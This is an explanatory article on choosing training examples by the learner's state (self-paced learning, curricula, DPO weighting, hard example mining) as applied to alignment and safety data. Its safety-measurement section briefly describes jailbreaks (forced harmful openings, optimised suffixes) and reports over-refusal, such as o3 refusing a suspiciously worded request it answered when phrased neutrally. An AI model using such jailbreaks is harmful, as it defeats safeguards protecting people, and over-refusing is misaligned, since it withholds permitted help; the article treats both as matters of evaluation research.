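# Lessons from self-paced learning and hard example mining for curating alignment data

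## What does it mean to choose training examples by the state of the learner?

Learner-dependent selection means choosing, weighting or ordering training examples by how well the model being trained, or a stand-in for it, performs on them. Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers and translation systems. More recently, they have tried them on language models, at the stage where developers train a model to prefer some answers to others and to refuse dangerous requests.

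A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training feeds it an example and scores the output with a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. A classifier's loss on an example is about 0.11 if it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.9), and 2.30 if it gives that label a probability of 0.1. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and each training step changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, a step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, usually chosen at random. A selection rule can therefore change which examples enter the batches, when they enter, or how much each one counts.

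Another frequently used quantity is the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. It is positive when the model gets the example right, negative when the model gets it wrong, and near zero when the model could easily give either answer.

The simplest way to select data is a fixed filter, which ignores the learner's state. It scores every candidate once, before training, and keeps those above a threshold. *OPUS* (2026), a paper on pretraining data, contrasts this with dynamic selection, which at each step draws a buffer of candidates, scores them with the current parameters, and trains on only a fraction of them. An example's usefulness changes during training. One that taught the model a lot in the first hour may teach it nothing by the tenth, and a fixed filter can't adjust for that.

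Rescoring examples takes extra computation. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) estimate that running a model on an example takes at most a third of the computation of training on it. Picking each batch from a pool ten times its size would then add at most 3.3 times the computation of the training step, although extra machines can do the scoring in parallel.

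Whether selecting examples during training is worthwhile seems to depend on the model and the score used to select them. *DataFlex* (2026) compared selection methods for language models under one framework. On Llama-3.2-3B, the static baseline reached an accuracy of 0.319 and two methods that chose data before training reached about 0.345, while every method that selected during training exceeded 0.427. On the larger Mistral-7B, the best method gained only 5.8 points over the baseline, and selecting by loss alone (0.400) did about as well as selecting at random (0.393).

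Many methods fall between these two extremes. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, run the model once before training to give each example a difficulty score (a number that ranks examples from easy to hard), then keep the scores fixed. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, take the score from a different, already aligned model so they can reuse one selection for many learners. Both methods count as learner-dependent here, but their scores can become outdated as the learner trains.

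Methods differ in how they use an example's score. Self-paced learning starts with easy examples, training only on those whose current loss is below a rising threshold. Hard example mining trains mostly on examples the current model gets wrong or nearly wrong. Data pruning uses the scores to discard part of the dataset before training. The first two favor opposite kinds of examples, and *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) treats the choice between them as an open question that depends on the setting.

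### How developers align a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may continue with more questions about capitals. The training that turns such a model into an assistant is called post-training, which Lambert divides into three kinds of optimisation.

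The first is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses, token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining.

The second uses comparisons. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). For a user who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, the chosen response might be warm and practical and the rejected one curt. Neither response is wrong. Comparisons are useful here because people often find it easier to say which of two answers they like than to write the ideal one.

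The classic way to use such comparisons comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. They then had the contractors rank model outputs for 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a network that gives any response a single score, fitted so that the gap between two scores predicts which response a person would prefer:

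probability that the chosen response wins = sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The last stage was reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. The model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely while penalizing the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

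*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on a stored set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Lambert reads the comparisons as showing that reinforcement learning performs slightly better, but says developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler to run.

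Lambert's third kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, as it can for many mathematics problems, so there is no need to model human preferences. The open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 reflects the proportions of the time, with about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs and only some 10,000 prompts for the verifiable stage. Reinforcement learning has since taken a much larger share of the compute, and several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and then distil them into one.

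Supervised fine-tuning and DPO usually train on a fixed dataset, so a selection rule can choose among finished examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training responses, which change as the model changes, and the developer mainly chooses prompts.

### What safety fine-tuning adds, and how researchers measure it

Safety fine-tuning uses the same methods for a narrower goal, which is to make the model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. In the version Kumar and colleagues study, each prompt comes with a safe response marked as chosen and an unsafe response marked as rejected.

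A simple choice between refusing and complying is brittle. In OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the company's o3 model two prompts asking for the same figures on igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An expert answer that seriously breaks the policy gets a reward of zero and a bare refusal gets a small one, so the model does best by giving whatever help the policy allows.

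Four measures recur in the experiments, and none of them is as solid as its percentage sign suggests.

The win rate, a measure of general quality, is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the model's response to one from a fixed opponent. In the AlpacaEval 2 set-up used in *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo wrote the opposing responses to 805 instructions and also acted as the judge. Longer answers tend to win, so researchers often report a length-controlled win rate as well. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), that correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

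The harmful response rate is the share of plainly harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. The attack success rate is the same measure for requests that use a jailbreak, an input built to get round refusals. One jailbreak forces the model to begin its reply with the opening words of a harmful answer, and another appends a string of characters that an optimiser has found to work.

Both rates depend on how harmfulness is judged. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic evaluators on the same outputs from two Llama models under the suffix attack. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One author labelled the same responses by hand and found similar rates for the two models, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama-2 the higher rate (4.4% against 1.9%), though the difference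 was not significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama-3 the higher rate (7.7% against 3.5%), largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

Figures from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods. Comparisons within one paper are safer but can still mislead, because the same judge can err at different rates on different systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case where one judge overstates an attack's success against one model, at 60%, and understates it against another, at 46%.

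Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The stock example, used in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is a question about how to kill a Python process, a routine way to stop a program. *XSTest* (2023), a widely used test of over-refusal, attributes it to models reacting to particular words rather than the whole request. Borderline cases are harder to score. In one from *OR-Bench* (2024), a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them, and the benchmark counts answering as correct.

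A safety result without an over-refusal figure is close to meaningless. A model that refused everything would have a harmful response rate of zero.

### The weighting already inside DPO

DPO needs a closer look, since it contains a learner-dependent rule of its own. It keeps two copies of the language model. One is in training. The other, the reference model, stays fixed and is normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. Write p for the probability that the model in training gives a response, and q for the probability that the reference model gives it. The implicit reward margin of a pair is then

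m = β × [ log( p(chosen) / q(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / q(rejected) ) ]

The margin measures how much more the probability of the chosen response has risen during training than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model and scaled by β. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point.

Rafailov and colleagues did not pick this expression for convenience. They began with the reinforcement learning problem above, reward minus a penalty for drift, whose best solution has a known form: the reference probability of each response, multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, that formula gives the reward of a response as β log(p/q) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is m, and putting it into the reward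 model's formula gives a chosen response that wins with probability sigmoid(m). The loss on one pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(m)

and its gradient is

−β × sigmoid(−m) × [ gradient of log p(chosen) − gradient of log p(rejected) ]

A gradient descent step on the bracketed term makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor sigmoid(−m) sets how much this pair contributes to the update.

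| Margin m | State of the pair | Loss | Gradient weight, sigmoid(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ranked correctly | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | undecided | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | ranked wrongly | 2.13 | 0.88 |

Other things equal, the wrongly ranked pair moves the parameters about seven times as much as the correctly ranked one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

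Training normally starts with the two copies of the model identical, so every pair begins with a margin of m = 0 and a weight of 0.50. The rule therefore weights all pairs equally until training changes the model.

"Ranked wrongly" here means relative to the reference model, so a pair can count as ranked correctly while the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 30 units of log-probability, and training cuts that lead to 10. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.12, but the model still gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. This may partly explain why DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model misranks at the outset, despite the emphasis in its gradient, a 2024 finding by Angelica Chen and others that Liu and colleagues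 cite.

DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly, even before anyone selects data. It does this both for subtle pairs worth learning and for label errors, where the chosen and rejected responses are swapped, because the margin doesn't distinguish between them. Selecting low-margin pairs for training adds to the loss's existing emphasis on difficulty, and dropping them partly undoes it.

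## What did self-paced and curriculum learning find?

The DPO loss gives the most weight to examples that the model gets badly wrong, whereas self-paced learning gives them no weight until late in training.

Self-paced learning grew out of curriculum learning, which Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2009. By analogy with schooling, curriculum learning shows the learner easy examples first, then harder ones. Their experiments mostly used toy data with an obvious ranking of difficulty, such as regular shapes against irregular ones. Real datasets rarely come with such a ranking, and what a person finds easy may not be easy for an algorithm. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, avoided the problem by using the learner's own loss to determine which examples are easy.

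### Choosing the examples and the parameters together

Their method gives every example a weight v, which is either 0 or 1, and looks for the weights and parameters that together minimise

sum over all examples of v × (loss − λ)

plus the usual penalty on large parameters. Here λ is the threshold. Including an example adds its loss to the total but also earns a credit of λ, so inclusion pays only when the loss is below λ. Without the credit, the best choice would be to set every weight to zero and train on nothing.

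Finding the parameters and the example weights at the same time is hard, so the algorithm alternates between them. It holds the parameters fixed and sets v to 1 for every example whose loss is below λ and to 0 for the rest. Then it holds v fixed and trains on the included examples. It raises λ and repeats these steps until every example is included. Kumar, Packer and Koller ran two rounds of ordinary training to get usable starting parameters, set the first λ high enough to include more than half the data, and multiplied it by 1.3 each time.

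Take four examples with losses of 0.2, 0.7, 1.5 and 4.0. At a threshold of 1, the first two are in and the total is (0.2 − 1) + (0.7 − 1) = −1.1. At a threshold of 2 the third joins them, and the total is −1.8 − 1.3 − 0.5 = −3.6. The fourth stays out until the threshold passes 4, or until training on the others brings its loss down. (In a real run all four losses would move after each update.)

Self-paced learning was meant to address a specific failure in training models with hidden variables, such as the position of the animal in a photograph labelled only "deer". The standard algorithm guesses the positions, fits the parameters to its guesses, and repeats, so a bad early guess about a cluttered photograph can distort the parameters and persist through every later round. Leaving out the cluttered photographs at first should help, and on the four tasks in the paper it mostly did, by modest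 amounts.

| Task | Test error, standard | Test error, self-paced | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping noun phrases that refer to the same thing | 15.4 | 14.9 | 1,183 s → 1,080 s |
| Finding DNA motifs (the protein with the largest gap) | 35.4% | 30.8% | 824 s → 1,287 s (all proteins) |
| Telling apart similar handwritten digits | n/a | lower for one pair of digits, equal for three | 18 min → 53 min |
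| Recognising mammals at unknown positions | 16.9% | 15.4% | 362 s → 482 s |

The DNA result is the clearest. The task was to predict whether a sequence binds to a given protein, without knowing where in the sequence the relevant pattern lies. In 100 runs, the standard algorithm ended up with a useless solution (50% test error) 18 times, and the self-paced one did once. On the other four proteins, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other. The mammal result is weaker than it looks, because each test set held only about 27 photographs and a gap of 1.5 points is less than half a photograph. So the self-paced method mainly protected against bad runs, and it took longer to train on three of the four tasks.

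### The capped loss underneath

It is not obvious what this alternation minimises overall, since the weights keep changing. Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, worked it out. For any given parameters the best weight is already known (1 below the threshold, 0 above it), so one can put it into the formula, and the weights disappear:

smallest value of v × (loss − λ) = min(loss, λ) − λ

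The last term doesn't depend on the parameters, so for a fixed threshold λ, self-paced learning minimises the sum of min(loss, λ), which is the ordinary loss with each example's contribution capped at λ.

| Loss | Weight at λ = 1 | Capped loss at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 2 | Capped loss at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.5 |
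| 4.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Sum | | 2.9 | | 4.4 |

Subtracting λ four times gives 2.9 − 4 = −1.1 and 4.4 − 8 = −3.6, the same totals as before.

The proof covers any rule whose weight falls as the loss grows, not only 0/1 weights. The hidden loss is the area under the weight curve from zero to the example's actual loss. Meng and colleagues also showed that the alternation is a majorisation–minimisation algorithm. Each round replaces the hidden objective with a simpler function that lies on or above it and touches it at the current parameters, then minimises the simpler function. The hidden objective therefore can't rise while the threshold stays fixed. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) later proved that the process converges to critical points of that objective, where the slope is zero. A critical point need not be the best solution available.

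Capped losses are a standard tool of robust estimation, the branch of statistics that fits models to data containing gross errors. Suppose the example with a loss of 4.0 is a picture of a cat labelled "dog". That loss means the classifier gives "dog" a probability of about 0.02. In ordinary training, an example pulls on the score of its own label with a strength of one minus that label's probability. The mislabelled picture therefore pulls with a strength of 0.98, more than five times the 0.18 of the correctly labelled example whose loss is 0.2. If the loss is capped at 2, small changes to the model don't change the picture's loss, so its gradient is zero.

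Suppose instead that the label is correct and the picture shows a dog curled up so that it looks like a cat. The loss is still 4.0, so the cap removes this example too. The model can learn it only indirectly, if training on other pictures happens to bring the example's loss under the threshold. The loss alone can't distinguish a mislabeled example from a hard but correctly labeled one. The DPO margin has the same limitation, but DPO gives more weight to both kinds of example, while self-paced learning drops them.

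Softer weights make little difference here. A linear version gives each example whose loss is below the threshold λ a weight of 1 − loss/λ, so at λ = 2 the four examples get weights of 0.9, 0.65, 0.25 and 0. The weights now decrease gradually instead of dropping to zero at the threshold, but the hard example is still excluded.

The protection is also temporary, at least in the original algorithm. The last round is ordinary training on the whole dataset, including the wrong labels, and self-pacing only gives that round a better starting point. Keeping the protection requires that the threshold stop rising, which also permanently excludes the difficult but correct examples.

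Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning*, tried to fix this by adding prior knowledge. They argue that a fixed curriculum depends on the quality of the prior knowledge used to design it and ignores the learner's progress, while pure self-pacing can't use prior knowledge and is therefore prone to overfitting. Their method combines both in one optimisation problem, which they compare to a teacher and a pupil working together, and they report an advantage on two tasks. Someone who trusts the label on the curled-up dog could, in principle, use the prior to favour that picture despite its loss, but this only helps with hard cases that somebody has already recognised as worth keeping.

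### Pacing functions and "competence"

A loss threshold is hard to set in advance because losses shrink as the model trains. Much of the later work instead controls how much of the dataset is in use. It ranks the examples once, from easy to hard, and a pacing function sets what fraction of them, starting with the easiest, can be sampled at each step.

The best-known one comes from machine translation. Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, call the open fraction the learner's competence, c. They reasoned that as the pool grows, any single newcomer is less likely to turn up in a batch, so newcomers should arrive more slowly. Making the rate of arrival inversely proportional to the size of the pool gives the equation dc/dt = P/c, where P is a constant. Its solution is a square root:

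c(t) = min( 1, √( t × (1 − c₀²)/T + c₀² ) )

Here t is the training step, T is the step at which the whole dataset becomes available, and c₀ is the fraction available at the start, which they set at 0.01. A quarter of the way to T, this schedule makes half the data available, whereas a linear schedule would make 26% available.

Platanios and colleagues ranked sentences by length or by the rarity of their words. On English to Vietnamese, the best curriculum raised a Transformer's BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) from 28.06 to 29.81, and reached the baseline's final score in 31% of the time. But the baseline was weak because it had no learning-rate schedule, which Transformers normally need. The learning rate scales every training step, and the usual schedule raises it gradually and then lowers it. With that schedule and no curriculum, the Transformer scored 29.77,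 so nearly all of the gain in quality disappears. On French to English, the curriculum still beat the Transformer with the schedule by about a point (35.83 against 34.88). On the much larger English–German dataset, where both models used the schedule, the curriculum raised the score from 27.95 to 30.16. At least on the Vietnamese data, training on easy sentences first seems to have had much the same effect as a learning-rate schedule. Platanios and colleagues more or less say so, since they offer their curriculum as a principled alternative to tuning a schedule.

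The name "competence" overstates what this quantity measures, because the formula uses the step count and nothing about how well the model is translating. T is the number of steps that an earlier run without a curriculum took to reach about 90% of its final score. *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) replaced the step count with the model's measured performance on a development set, on the grounds that a model with little data improves slowly at first and a fixed schedule doesn't allow for that.

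### Does the order itself matter?

A curriculum with a pacing function changes both the order of the examples and the size of the pool. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, separated these effects in a study of more than 25,000 image classifiers. They scored each picture's difficulty by how consistently networks trained without it predicted its label. They then tried 180 pacing functions on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets with three orders: easiest first, hardest first, and random. In the random version, the pool grows on the same schedule, but pictures are added at random.

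In standard training, none of the three orders helped. They did about equally well, and on CIFAR-10 the random order had the best average result. Many curricula did beat the average ordinary run, but choosing the best of 180 schedules favors lucky runs. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues sorted 540 ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group as the baseline. Against that baseline, no curriculum had a statistically significant lead.

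Part of the reason may be that networks already learn examples in a particular order without being given a curriculum. Across 142 combinations of architecture and training method, networks of similar design learned the images in a similar order. Training on the easiest images first barely changed that order, while training on the hardest first changed it but didn't improve the results.

Easiest-first order helped when training was short or labels were noisy. Order made no difference in the standard run of 35,200 steps, or 100 passes through the data, or in a run half as long. Easiest-first was ahead at five passes and further ahead at one. At one pass, a growing pool of randomly ordered examples also beat ordinary training, so some of the gain came from the small pool. When the experimenters shuffled the labels of 20% to 80% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, easiest-first won by a large margin at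 every noise level. At 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules in effect never let the noisy pictures in, which amounts to using a capped loss and never lifting the cap. Both patterns held on a larger set of food photographs, including a version with naturally noisy labels.

This is strong evidence against sorting clean data by difficulty for a long training run. It is weaker evidence about self-paced learning, because the experimenters computed every score before training began, and they state that their set-up can't represent a curriculum that depends on the state of the learner. Rescoring during training might not have changed much, since their difficulty scores mostly agreed with one another. The one exception was the training loss of a ResNet-18 network after 180 epochs (passes through the data). It no longer tracked the other scores, probably because the network had memorised the pictures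 and its loss was near zero on all of them. A loss threshold can only sort examples before the network memorises them.

### Curricula in language-model pretraining

Wu and colleagues used short runs and noisy labels to imitate the training of large text models, in which most of the data is used only once and much of it comes from the web. Pretraining is therefore the natural place to look for a benefit from a curriculum.

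In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) found that ordering text by difficulty can speed up pretraining. They pretrained over 200 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens, and ordered the text by scores such as vocabulary diversity, compressibility and length. In the better settings, models matched the randomly trained baseline in 18% to 45% fewer steps, although the 45% figure counts a model as matching once it came within half a percent of the baseline's best result. With strict easy-to-hard order, the lead was clearest over the first 4 billion of 10 billion tokens and then narrowed. Easy-first order worked best as a warm-up: models that began with 10 billion ordered tokens and continued on shuffled text finished up to 3.5% ahead of the baseline.

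Easy-first training helps partly because it postpones bad text, which pruning could also remove, and partly because of the order itself. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues took the text that a model had seen up to its best checkpoint, shuffled it, and trained a new model on it. The new model beat the random baseline but did worse than the ordered run.

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was the worst of their six scores. It is a version of the loss, so it is also the closest of the six to the self-paced criterion. Ordering the data from low to high perplexity gave strong early gains and then a drop, apparently because the web text with the highest perplexity is often junk and the schedule left it all for the end. On the robust-estimation reading, a threshold that keeps rising should eventually let the errors in.

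These runs also used a constant learning rate, which is unusual. Developers normally lower the rate towards the end of training, and Luo, Sun and colleagues argue in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025) that this is why so many curricula disappoint. An update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so lowering the rate gives the last examples the smallest weight. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens sorted from low to high quality. At a constant rate, sorting clearly beat shuffling, but the advantage shrank as they made the decay longer or deeper. When they lowered the rate only to about a third of its peak and averaged the last few checkpoints to reduce noise, the sorted run was 1.64% ahead of shuffled data with standard decay on benchmark average.

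Quality is different from difficulty, but a decaying learning rate gives less weight to later examples however the data is ordered. An easy-to-hard curriculum therefore gives less weight to the hard examples. This helps if they are mostly errors, but wastes them if they are what the model is meant to learn from.

Two papers from 2026 support the claim that the best data order depends on the learning-rate schedule, so a comparison of data orders is incomplete unless it names the schedule. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the share of curated data over the last 10% of training. This gave the best score of four configurations (38.10) when the learning rate stayed high until that point and then fell quickly, but it scored slightly worse than leaving the share unchanged when the rate followed a smooth cosine decay. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be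 Designed Together* (2026) reports over 250 runs that fixed the amount of mathematical text and varied when it was introduced. Saving all of it for the end was the best two-stage plan under a constant rate, but mixing it in earlier worked better when the rate fell throughout training. In all 19 sweeps, the best results came from keeping the rate high well after the new data arrived and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the training that remained after that point.

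The benefit of sorting training data may depend on model size. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models for 300 billion tokens, far longer than Zhang and colleagues did, and sorted the text by word frequency, by the age at which people learn its words, or by the variety of its verbs. In models of up to 160 million parameters, random order led to late instability that the sorted orders avoided. At 410 million, the difference had nearly disappeared, and they don't treat their 1-billion-parameter runs as evidence of a lasting benefit. Zhang and colleagues did see gains at 1 and 3 billion parameters, but they used different scores and shorter runs, so it is unsettled whether sorting helps larger models.

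Direction mattered in the small models, since reversing the verb order removed much of the gain in accuracy. But no ordering helped on every task. Sorting by verb variety improved scores on one type of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, while sorting by frequency lowered scores on superlative quantifiers by about 14 points. Every ordering also changed something besides difficulty. Sorting by word frequency, for example, moved computer code to the start of training and general web text to the end, and Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effects of difficulty from those of such changes.

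### Curricula in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to alignment work, and the results there are weaker. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which a curriculum should work well. These were synthetic arithmetic and logic puzzles in which hard problems are built out of easy ones, so the number of reasoning steps measures difficulty. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on the easier levels, using supervised learning and reinforcement learning, and tested them on harder levels than those used in training. Easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules gave no consistent gain over random order. For example, with reinforcement learning on one type of arithmetic problem, Llama-3.2-1B's score on chains of 11 or more steps rose from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with easy-first order.

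Mordig and colleagues note that they measured final accuracy under a fixed budget, and that a curriculum might still reach it sooner. Their puzzles also have no wrong labels or ambiguity, so they lack the condition under which Wu and colleagues saw the largest benefit. But the result is still hard to dismiss as a test of whether models build hard skills from easy ones when examples are ordered to help them do so.

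Other fine-tuning experiments do find differences, but not in a stable direction. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) ran mathematical training data forwards and backwards under five kinds of difficulty score, and found that the better direction depended on the ability of the model, the complexity of the task and the score. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three tasks and got three different winners:

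| Task | Easy to hard | Half curriculum, half random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | **0.205** | 0.190 | 0.164 |
| Synthetic mathematics | 0.350 | **0.390** | 0.353 |
| Programming | 0.580 | 0.582 | **0.607** |

Their explanation is the most useful part. By the last stage of an easy-to-hard curriculum, the model trains only on the hardest level, and the question is what that does to the easier ones. Write g(easy) and g(hard) for the gradients of the loss on an easy level and on the hardest one. To a first approximation, one step on hard examples lowers the easy loss in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients, and one step on easy examples lowers it in proportion to the inner product of g(easy) with itself. The ratio is what Ding and Ye call relative transfer:

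relative transfer = g(easy)·g(hard) / g(easy)·g(easy)

A ratio of 1 means that training on hard examples improves performance at the easy level as much as training on easy examples does. A ratio of 0 means it has no effect on the easy level, and a negative ratio means it does harm. The ratio was consistently high for Sudoku, so ending on the hardest puzzles did no harm. It was much lower for the mathematics and programming tasks, where the model needed to keep seeing easier problems. This explanation covers forgetting as well as learning, and it suggests measuring the ratio before choosing an order for the examples.

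Most of these studies still fix the difficulty score in advance, as Kumar, Smith and Yadav do for safety preference data. *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier curricula for instruction data because their rigid scores prevent the schedule from adjusting. Ding and Ye adjust their schedule during training, giving more practice to levels that receive too little transfer from the current one. Their method beat the best fixed schedule on all three tasks, by 2.6 points on Sudoku, 3.8 on mathematics and 1.2 on programming. The schedule depends on the learner through agreement between gradients, but the levels stay fixed. Neither Ding and Ye nor Mordig and colleagues tried the original self-paced rule.

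## When does training on the hardest examples help?

Self-paced learning holds back the examples with the highest loss, while hard example mining trains almost entirely on them. Hard example mining has worked well in some fields for decades. It developed in object detection, where the task is to find every car, bottle or person in a photograph and draw a box around each one.

An object detector classifies many regions of an image as either a kind of object or background, and nearly all of them are background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) puts the imbalance at up to 100,000 background regions per object for detectors that slide a window over the whole image, and about 70 for those that start from a list of promising regions. Much of this background is sky or grass, which a model soon learns to recognize as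 background, so a random batch contains little that it can still learn from.

In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio used an early form of hard example mining to train a face detector. They trained it on all their face images and a small random set of background images, ran it, added its false alarms to the training set, and trained it again. Safety teams now use much the same loop when they attack a language model and retrain it on the attacks that worked. Felzenszwalb and others later proved that, for an older kind of classifier called a support vector machine, a version of this loop reaches the same solution as training on the whole dataset. A support vector machine has zero loss on any example it gets right by a wide enough margin, so leaving those examples out doesn't change the solution. Neural networks usually train with a loss that never quite reaches zero, so the guarantee doesn't carry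 over to them.

### Online hard example mining

The loop also has to freeze the model while it searches for mistakes, which is too slow for a deep network that needs hundreds of thousands of small training steps. Online hard example mining (OHEM), the method of Shrivastava and colleagues, searches inside each batch instead. They applied it to Fast R-CNN, a detector that receives each image together with about 2,000 candidate regions. A training step uses two images:

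1. The network processes each image once, producing a map of features that all its regions share.
2. A smaller network on top of that map computes the loss of every candidate region, about 4,000 in total.
3. The algorithm removes near-duplicates. It keeps the region with the highest loss, discards any lower-loss region that overlaps it by more than 0.7 (the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together), and repeats this with the next highest.
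4. It takes the 64 remaining regions with the highest losses in each image and backpropagates only those, meaning that it computes gradients for them and ignores the rest.

Without the third step, one bad mistake could fill much of the batch, because boxes a few pixels apart have nearly the same loss.

Standard Fast R-CNN chose its training regions by rules of thumb. A quarter of each batch had to be objects, and background regions had to overlap an object slightly because those were assumed to be the confusing ones. Online hard example mining (OHEM) needs neither rule because it picks the regions with the highest loss. If a class appears too rarely in the batches, the loss on its regions rises until OHEM picks them.

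| Benchmark | Fast R-CNN, average precision | With OHEM |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 67.2 | 69.9 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| MS COCO | 19.7 | 22.6 |

(Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms. COCO uses a stricter version.)

Only part of this gain comes from picking hard regions. Training on large batches of 2,048 regions without any mining, with a retuned learning rate, raised Shrivastava and colleagues' VOC 2007 score from 67.2 to 68.7. Mining added the last 1.2 points. It also gave the lowest average loss over all regions, including the easy ones, so the detector did not improve on hard regions by getting worse at the rest. Mining lengthened each training step from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds.

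### Focal loss

OHEM drops every easy region outright. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept all the regions and shrank the weight of the easy ones. Their detector classifies about 100,000 regions per image in a single pass, with no earlier stage to weed out background. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the ordinary loss is −log p, and the focal loss is

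focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

The factor (1 − p)^γ is close to 1 when the model is badly wrong and close to 0 when it is confidently right. The number γ sets how sharply the weight falls, and γ = 0 gives back the ordinary loss. Suppose an image has 10,000 easy regions with p = 0.9 and ten hard ones with p = 0.1:

| | Ordinary loss | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One easy region | 0.105 | 0.00105 |
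| One hard region | 2.30 | 1.87 |
| All 10,000 easy regions | 1,054 | 10.5 |
| All 10 hard regions | 23 | 18.7 |
| Hard regions' share of the total | 2% | 64% |

Each easy region has a small loss, but there are so many that their total loss far exceeds that of the hard regions. The focal loss cuts the easy regions' contribution a hundredfold and barely changes that of the hard ones.

On COCO, the focal loss scored 34.0, compared with 31.1 for an ordinary loss with the best fixed weights for objects and background. With a larger network, it scored 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best of several OHEM settings. Putting even more emphasis on hard examples by raising γ from 2 to 5 lowered the score from 34.0 to 32.2.

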